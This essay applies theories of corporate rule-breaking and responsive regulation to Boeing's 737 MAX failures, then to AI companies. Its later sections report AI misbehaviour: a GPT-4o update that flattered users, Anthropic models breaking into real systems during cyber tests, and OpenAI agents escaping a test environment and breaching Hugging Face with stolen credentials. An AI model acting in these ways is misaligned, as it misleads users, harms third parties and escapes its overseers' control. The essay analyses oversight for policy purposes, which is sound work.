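Regulators often have to act before they know why a company failed. The FAA grounded aircraft and limited Boeing's production within weeks of the door-plug accident in January 2024, and the NTSB never established whether factory workers had been under harmful pressure. Regulators can still compare remedies by asking how well each would work if its assumed cause were wrong.

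### Three kinds of rule-breaking company

In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz set out three theories of why companies break the law, based on interviews with American regulators and businesses. Each theory gives the regulator a different job:

- An **amoral calculator** breaks a rule when it expects to profit. The regulator should behave like a police officer, looking for violations and punishing them.
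- A **political citizen** generally obeys the law but resists a rule it considers unreasonable. The regulator should behave like a politician, explaining the rule and changing it if the company has a point.
- An **incompetent organisation** means to comply but lacks the knowledge or management to do it. The regulator should behave like a consultant and teach it.

Boeing has behaved a little like all three. The 2013 agreement not to present MCAS to outsiders as new looks like calculation. Boeing acted as a political citizen when it argued openly for keeping the older crew alerts on its newest MAX versions. The engineer who thought MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty was mistaken.

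Mixtures like this may be normal. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) cites research that casts doubt on whether the three reasons for breaking rules are distinct. Sorting a company's individual decisions into these categories is probably more useful than sorting whole companies.

Many regulators have assumed that calculators are rare. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of people would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the government punished the 5 percent. Coglianese (2024) argues in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism* that regulators need to do more than pursue a few "bad apples". *Building Better Compliance* adds that the percentages probably vary between industries and periods, with more resistance where companies are under economic stress, violations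 are hard to detect or compliance is expensive.

The last two conditions applied to the MAX, since the FAA depended on Boeing for information and simulator training would have been costly. A regulator dealing with a company like Boeing should therefore not assume that the chance of deliberate evasion is only 5 percent. Bowles's figures also measure only whether companies are willing to obey, not whether they know how.

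### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Advice is wasted on a company that risks safety for profit, because it already understands the danger or could easily find out about it. The company may even welcome the advice, because it keeps the regulator busy teaching instead of collecting evidence.

Punishing an incompetent company can be worse than doing nothing, because it gives employees a reason to hide their mistakes. Punishing a political citizen tends to produce lawsuits and resentment. Kagan and Scholz concluded that enforcement based on any one of their theories backfires when the violation has a different cause.

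Suppose a company like Boeing has a 10 percent chance of putting an aircraft with a deadly design flaw into service over the next decade. The regulator can afford either more investigators and heavier penalties, or more engineers to help the company find its mistakes. The table shows the chance of such a flaw under each programme, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Programme | If the company is calculating | If the company is incompetent |
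|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 2% | 12% |
| Expert help | 9% | 3% |

Punishment raises the incompetent company's risk from 10 to 12 percent because its employees start hiding errors. If *q* is the probability that the company is calculating, the expected risks, in percent, are:

- punishment: 2*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 12 − 10*q*
- expert help: 9*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 6*q*

The two are equal when *q* is about 56 percent. Above that the regulator should punish, and below it the regulator should help.

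A third programme makes the company disclose design changes, has outsiders review them and protects employees who report problems. Suppose it reduces the risk to 5 percent whatever the cause.

| Probability that the company is calculating | Punishment | Expert help | Disclosure, review and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 80% | 4% | 7.8% | 5% |

The third programme is the best of the three whenever *q* is between 33 and 70 percent, though it is never the best choice for a regulator who is sure of the cause. Many people who have read the evidence about Boeing would put *q* in that range.

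The result depends on how far punishment lowers a calculating company's risk, and 2 percent may be optimistic. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties, whether they target the company or the managers themselves. If punishment lowered the risk only to 6 percent, it would not be the best of the three programmes at any value of *q*.

The table also shows the value of a correct diagnosis. At *q* = 50 percent, a regulator who could find out the cause would choose punishment or help accordingly and face an average risk of 2.5 percent, half the risk under the third programme. That is a good reason to fund thorough investigations, but they take a long time, and the company keeps designing and building aircraft in the meantime.

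The two columns leave out the view that commercial pressure produces incompetence. If that view is right, expert help may fail because engineers have no time to use it, and punishment may fail because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. Outside review could still work, but only if the reviewers can delay the project. Otherwise the deadline will take priority over their objections too.

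### Starting gently and escalating

A regulator can also try one remedy and see how the company reacts. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion. If that failed, regulators would move to warnings, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. They would treat the company more gently again if it reformed.

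Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite says companies cooperate at the bottom partly because they know the regulator can escalate. Persuasion is also much cheaper than going to court, so the regulator can deal with more companies.

The company's response also gives information about the cause. Suppose 80 percent of incompetent companies improve after receiving advice, but only 20 percent of calculating ones do. A regulator who began with *q* at 50 percent and saw no improvement should raise it to

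(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent

At that point, punishment is the best programme in the table above, and the regulator has diagnosed the cause without having to read anyone's private messages.

Scholz later found some support for this approach. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz, 1997) reports that workplace safety regulators who cooperated with companies, and punished them less often but more severely, reduced injuries more than regulators who relied on deterrence. He still wanted agencies to have large penalties in reserve, because the biggest penalty they can credibly threaten determines their bargaining power. However, the evidence is thin. Sally Simpson and her colleagues complained that little research compared punitive strategies with self-regulation.

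The criminal case against Boeing shows how escalation can go wrong. Prosecutors escalated from a deferred prosecution agreement to a guilty plea, then agreed to drop the case without an independent monitor. The government could call this forgiveness, since it said Boeing had made meaningful progress. But escalating penalties and then forgiving companies that reform works only if the regulator can tell real reform from a good presentation, and a monitor would have helped it do so.

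### When the first failure kills hundreds

One of the several problems Baldwin and Black list with the pyramid is especially serious for aviation. Where a company's failure could be catastrophic, moving up step by step may not be feasible, and the regulator may have to start near the top.

Escalation depends on small failures that a regulator can respond to. A careless factory has plenty of minor injuries, so an inspector can advise, warn and fine it before anyone dies. The MAX had been in airline service for 17 months when MCAS first misfired on an airline flight, and the first crash, which killed 189 people, came the next morning. A regulator waiting to see whether Boeing responded to persuasion would have seen nothing wrong until after that crash.

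One option is for the regulator to escalate enforcement in response to earlier failures, such as a safety assessment that nobody updated or a worrying simulator test result that never reached the FAA. The regulator can do this only if it knows about those failures, which is an argument for mandatory disclosure.

Another option is to separate stopping a dangerous activity from punishing the company. The FAA can ground an aircraft without deciding whether anyone lied, and grounding protects passengers equally well whether the danger came from a calculated risk or an honest mistake. According to Baldwin and Black, Braithwaite later moved in this direction. He still wanted regulators to negotiate first, but thought they should then deter rational companies and incapacitate incompetent ones, for example by revoking their licences.

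This is almost the opposite of Kagan and Scholz's advice to teach incompetent companies. Both can be right, because the right treatment depends on how much harm the company could do before it learns. A regulator can also stop the company first and teach it afterwards.

A penalty can be too severe to use. Governments are very unlikely to shut down one of the world's two main makers of large airliners, and Boeing knows it. Smaller restrictions are more credible. The FAA has grounded particular models, limited monthly production and taken over issuing airworthiness certificates without threatening Boeing's existence.

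Some critics also think responsive regulation is unfair. Baldwin and Black describe the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that it bases the penalty on how cooperative a company is rather than how much harm it did. A cooperative company whose mistake killed hundreds of people could receive a lighter penalty than an uncooperative one that filed a form late. This is a strong objection to using responsive regulation to decide what a company deserves, but a weaker one to using it to prevent future accidents.

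### What random inspections achieved

The best evidence for a remedy that can be chosen without knowing the cause comes from workplace safety. The effect of inspections is normally hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to be more dangerous than others, and their injuries would often fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces the regulator had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The published 95 percent confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic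 scale. Converted to percentages, they are reductions of roughly 2 to 16 percent in injuries and 8 to 40 percent in costs, which makes a benefit fairly certain but leaves its size uncertain.

Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He also found no detectable loss of jobs, pay or sales. Using many assumptions, he estimated that each inspection saved about $230,000 over five years in medical costs, lost earnings and lost production.

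The study is not quite a randomised experiment. The US Department of Labor, which reviewed it, points out that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the regulator's original pool, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected workplaces they visited. The department rates the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate", but notes that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

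Inspections could reduce injuries whether the cause is profit or incompetence, because they make managers who had been saving money on safety expect to be caught and reveal hazards that managers had not noticed. Levine mentions that companies might fix a specific violation, learn something from the inspector or become more aware of safety.

Scholz's earlier research with Wayne Gray favours the second route. Safety improved after inspections that imposed penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference. They suggested that an inspection draws busy managers' attention to risks they have overlooked, and that managers then act because accidents are expensive. Deterrence may still play a part, since Scholz also says that a higher chance of detection discourages violations. The regulator can benefit from both routes without knowing which one is operating.

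Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers, was unimpressed, saying in *The evidence is in* that it would be a bigger story if enforcement had no effect after 42 years. That is reasonable, although Levine lists several older studies that found no effect.

The results don't transfer easily to Boeing. The companies in the study had 34 employees on average. An inspector can also see a missing guard on a machine, but couldn't have found the fault in MCAS by walking around a factory. The equivalent of a surprise inspection for aircraft design would be for an engineer from outside the project to pick a safety assessment at random and redo it.

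### Measures that suit both diagnoses

Companies already spend heavily on compliance systems meant to work under either diagnosis. In *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, Baer (2025) says corporate compliance has two purposes, deterring wrongdoing and getting information to people who can use it. She puts the market for compliance services at more than $30 billion, including nearly $5 billion for training. Boeing's breach of its 2021 agreement with prosecutors shows that having a compliance system on paper is not enough. Three more specific measures seem promising.

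**Mandatory disclosure** would require a company to tell the regulator about design changes, failed tests and the assumptions behind its safety ratings. If the company is incompetent, an outsider may notice the mistake, and someone inside has to understand the system well enough to describe it. If the company is calculating, it must either reveal the danger or commit an offence that is easier to prove than knowingly risking lives.

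Levine gives an example of how penalties for concealment can improve information. In the late 1980s the federal workplace safety agency imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled. These factories had presumably not become twice as dangerous, so they must have started recording more of their injuries.

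The main drawback of disclosure is that it can give regulators more information than they can absorb. Boeing did mention MCAS to the FAA many times, but the information was scattered across its certification documents. A useful rule would require a short, complete account of each critical system and an update whenever the system changes. Companies will also worry that victims' lawyers could use these accounts in court, so they will have a reason to write as vaguely as the rule allows.

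In an **independent review**, people who don't depend on the project for pay or promotion check its most dangerous assumptions. They might know something the company's engineers don't, and they have less reason to accept a convenient answer. Scholz argues for such duplication because companies, insurers and public agencies learn from different experience and so overlook different things. If a company misses one serious flaw in ten and a reviewer misses three in ten, both will miss three in 100, provided their mistakes are independent.

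Independent reviews often won't be worthwhile. Boeing and the FAA shared a poorly tested assumption about how quickly pilots would react, so a reviewer who accepted it would have missed the same danger. A second check may also make the first team less careful, and review takes time, which is expensive for a company racing a rival. It makes sense to reserve full independent review for changes that could kill people if the company is wrong, such as giving software more power over the flight controls.

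**Protected reporting** lets employees take a concern past their managers without losing pay or promotion. It helps an incompetent company learn what its staff know, and it makes a calculating company more likely to get caught. Braithwaite found that safety directors in coal mines took concerns past head office by privately telling inspectors about hazards it had refused to pay to fix. They expected head office to pay if the inspector insisted.

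Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and somebody has to investigate them all. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a year and spends $20,000 on each, or $20 million in total. The MAX crisis had cost Boeing $22.5 billion by 2020, so the investigations would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of such a crisis by about 0.09 percentage points.

It is harder to decide how far to protect people who report their own mistakes. Complete immunity would let someone who deliberately misled the regulator escape punishment by confessing first, so the protection should cover errors but not earlier lies about them. Even then, employees have to believe they will be protected, and some of Boeing's authorized representatives still had doubts in 2024.

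## The same dispute about AI companies

Many people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use Boeing as a warning about companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival system, Claude. They disagree about what lesson to draw, much as people disagree about why Boeing failed.

### What writers on AI take from Boeing

The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) argues that AI executives aren't evil and probably mean what they say about safety, but that they are tempted to take shortcuts as a launch date approaches, and one meant as an exception can become a habit. The essay blames an autopilot flaw, when MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. It also says Boeing had pleaded guilty, when Boeing had only agreed to a plea that a judge later rejected. Neither mistake affects the argument about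 shortcuts.

In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen and Boeing both did it and are still very large companies. Yudkowsky and Soares are responding to the hope that the most reckless AI companies will be too incompetent to build anything dangerous.

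Boeing is a weaker example than they suggest. They say its managers knew about the flaws in MCAS and downplayed them, which fits the months between the crashes much better than the years of design. Boeing's survival is also poor evidence that cutting corners is profitable, because airlines had only one other large supplier. But their conclusion doesn't depend on either claim. Boeing sold hundreds of MAXs before the first crash, so a company can be good enough to build a product and still be bad at finding out whether it is safe.

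Other people in AI safety worry most about organisational skill. One popular plan is to use each generation of AI, once its makers trust it, to help make the next generation safe. Even if this works technically, somebody has to decide at every step whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be ready to stop. Stopping is hard because it leaves employees without work, and researchers who disagree can take what they know to a rival. A company could therefore fail in this way even if all its staff feared the danger.

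Better organisation cannot fix every kind of ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody using anything like today's methods could build an AI far more capable than humans without causing a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic could probably cope if AI safety mainly requires caring about the problem and running a company very well, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

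### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

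OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened:

1. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.
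2. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
3. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
4. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
5. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

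This looks like incompetence, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not included it in its launch tests. OpenAI also expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, just as Boeing had treated MCAS, a powerful new function, as a small addition to an old one.

But the mistake also favoured the company, since people tend to keep using a product they like. OpenAI could measure ratings and usage, but not what worried the testers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers shift their effort towards whatever their employer can measure, and OpenAI similarly gave its measurements more weight than the experts' judgment. That could happen without anyone deciding to trade users' welfare for growth.

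This account is OpenAI's own and quotes no internal messages, so readers can't check whether anyone mentioned growth or a deadline. OpenAI's quick reversal is a good sign, but withdrawing software costs far less than grounding a fleet of aircraft. A better test is whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics are good.

### What Anthropic missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

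Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test records. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent for the search, partly to disclose the incidents quickly, and that the agent missed some relevant records. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and then found a fourth break-in. It widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

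Incompetence is the natural explanation here, because Anthropic gained nothing from overlooking a case it would have to disclose later, and it was rushing to publish bad news. An outside review helped even before the reviewers had read anything, because Anthropic had to organize its records for them.

In August Anthropic also published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on its models. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was late to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

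METR reviewed the report in two parts. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

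In both reviews METR was less confident than Anthropic, so Anthropic's errors, if they were errors, were in its own favour. We would expect this if commercial pressure shaped Anthropic's judgment, but also if Anthropic was just overconfident in the ordinary way. A reviewer who looks for overconfidence will also mostly find errors in that direction. Much of the evidence was ambiguous, and METR says that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret this evidence.

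The public can't check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would remove the same passages whether it was protecting its lead over competitors or trying not to speed up a dangerous race.

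Some critics don't trust METR either. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't one, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close ties to the people it reviews. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties are a good reason to discount METR's reassurances, but they make its criticisms more credible, since people with friends at a company have less reason to criticize it.

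### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation.

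OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

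The three published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- **Tomek Korbak** was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
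- **Jasmine Wang** says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Mikita Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

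If Balesni is right, OpenAI punished people for doing safety work, which is a severe incentive problem. OpenAI's account is that it enforced ordinary rules on confidential information, and a company with dangerous technology does need such rules. A third possibility is that OpenAI was badly organised. The three say the company was still developing its policies for the investigation as they worked. If so, they could have believed they were following the rules while their managers believed they were breaking them.

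To choose between these accounts, an outsider would need to know what the written rules were that summer, what material each person shared, and how OpenAI treated other employees who made similar mistakes. None of that is public. Both sides also have obvious reasons to present themselves well.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the risks of self-policing. This is partly true even if OpenAI was right about the three employees, because others who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may decide it is safer to say less. The three say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though they don't say how many.

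### Motives other than money

People argue about whether anyone at Boeing knew of the danger, whereas some AI executives talk openly about the danger of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Ignorance of the general danger can't explain why someone who believes this continues to develop AI, although he may still be mistaken about a particular system. Profit doesn't easily explain it either, since nobody could enjoy the money after the worst outcomes.

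The Center for AI Policy suggests that executives also care about their personal legacy. Another motive is the belief that a worse company or government will build the technology first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building it first. He also argues that a careful company can lead a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field.

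An example with invented numbers shows how someone who cares only about safety could decide to race. Suppose that only the first AI matters, and that a company and its rival each have a 50 percent chance of finishing first. The rival's AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company slows down, it halves the risk from its own AI, but its chance of finishing first falls to 20 percent.

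| What the company believes | Total risk if it races | Total risk if it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Its AI is half as dangerous as the rival's | 15% | 17% |
| Its AI is as dangerous as the rival's | 20% | 18% |

In the first row, racing gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%, while slowing down gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. So a company should race if it really is much safer than its rival, and slow down if it is not. Employees at each company have strong reason to believe that theirs is the much safer one. This is like the unnoticed pressure on Boeing's engineers, except that it comes partly from a wish to do good. A fine would do little to deter people who think they are preventing a catastrophe.

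### No type certificate and no crash investigators

Boeing had to obtain a type certificate before it could sell the MAX. The United States has no equivalent for AI models. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy complained that the government could not even require companies to test their models. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which concerns disclosure and does not require approval before release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) discusses the choices California still faces in putting the act into practice.

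An AI certifier would also have less evidence to rely on than aviation regulators, who can set numerical limits on failures because engineers have studied them for decades. Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "low". Amodei once told Congress that powerful AI models would be like cars or aeroplanes, useful but lethal if badly designed. Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison disingenuous, given how likely Amodei thinks a catastrophe is.

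The difference in investigations may matter more for the dispute about motives. The NTSB does not need Boeing's permission to investigate a crash, and the House committee obtained a huge number of records on the MAX. OpenAI chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it, though METR says nothing was removed and no conclusions changed. As long as companies decide what investigators can see and publish, outsiders will rarely get candid messages like those that made it possible to tell ignorance from deceit at Boeing.

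AI has one advantage over aviation in that AI companies have already had several smaller failures that regulators could learn from, if the companies disclose them. MCAS misfired on only one airline flight before it killed anyone.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. They can be sorted by the cause each one addresses:

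| Measure | Cause it mainly addresses | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Incompetence | Companies must look for dangers they might have overlooked |
| Testing and auditing | Both | Outsiders can find mistakes and catch companies hiding them |
| Evaluators working inside companies | Both | They see what staff see but don't depend on the project's success |
| Speed limits on AI that improves AI | Incentives | A company can wait without falling behind rivals that must wait too |
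| Pacing the most advanced AI | Incentives | Companies gain less from rushing |

The speed limit would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would also address incompetence, since researchers could use it to look for faults. But the limit would reduce the pressure to race only if it covered every serious competitor, including those in China, which an American law can't do alone. A law could answer one of Gyges's objections by giving the evaluators authority that a company can't withdraw. The five headings don't include protection for employees who report problems, which looks like an omission after the dismissals at OpenAI.

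Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for example when large companies support rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If complying cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it, while one with $500 million would spend 20 percent. Pacing could also help whichever company is ahead when the rules begin, because rivals would find it harder to catch up.

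Congress could reduce the first problem by exempting small companies that don't build the most advanced models. The charge is also weaker against the embedded evaluators, because they would see Anthropic's own secrets. Amodei says the company has already begun working with some. Critics have better evidence in an earlier Anthropic draft bill that leaked. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

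A company can support a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that the rule would make people safer. When Congress let Boeing keep its older crew alerts on the newest MAXs, it required two safety improvements in return. Congress could treat Amodei's proposal the same way, by adopting the measures that would reduce the danger and adding some that Anthropic did not ask for.
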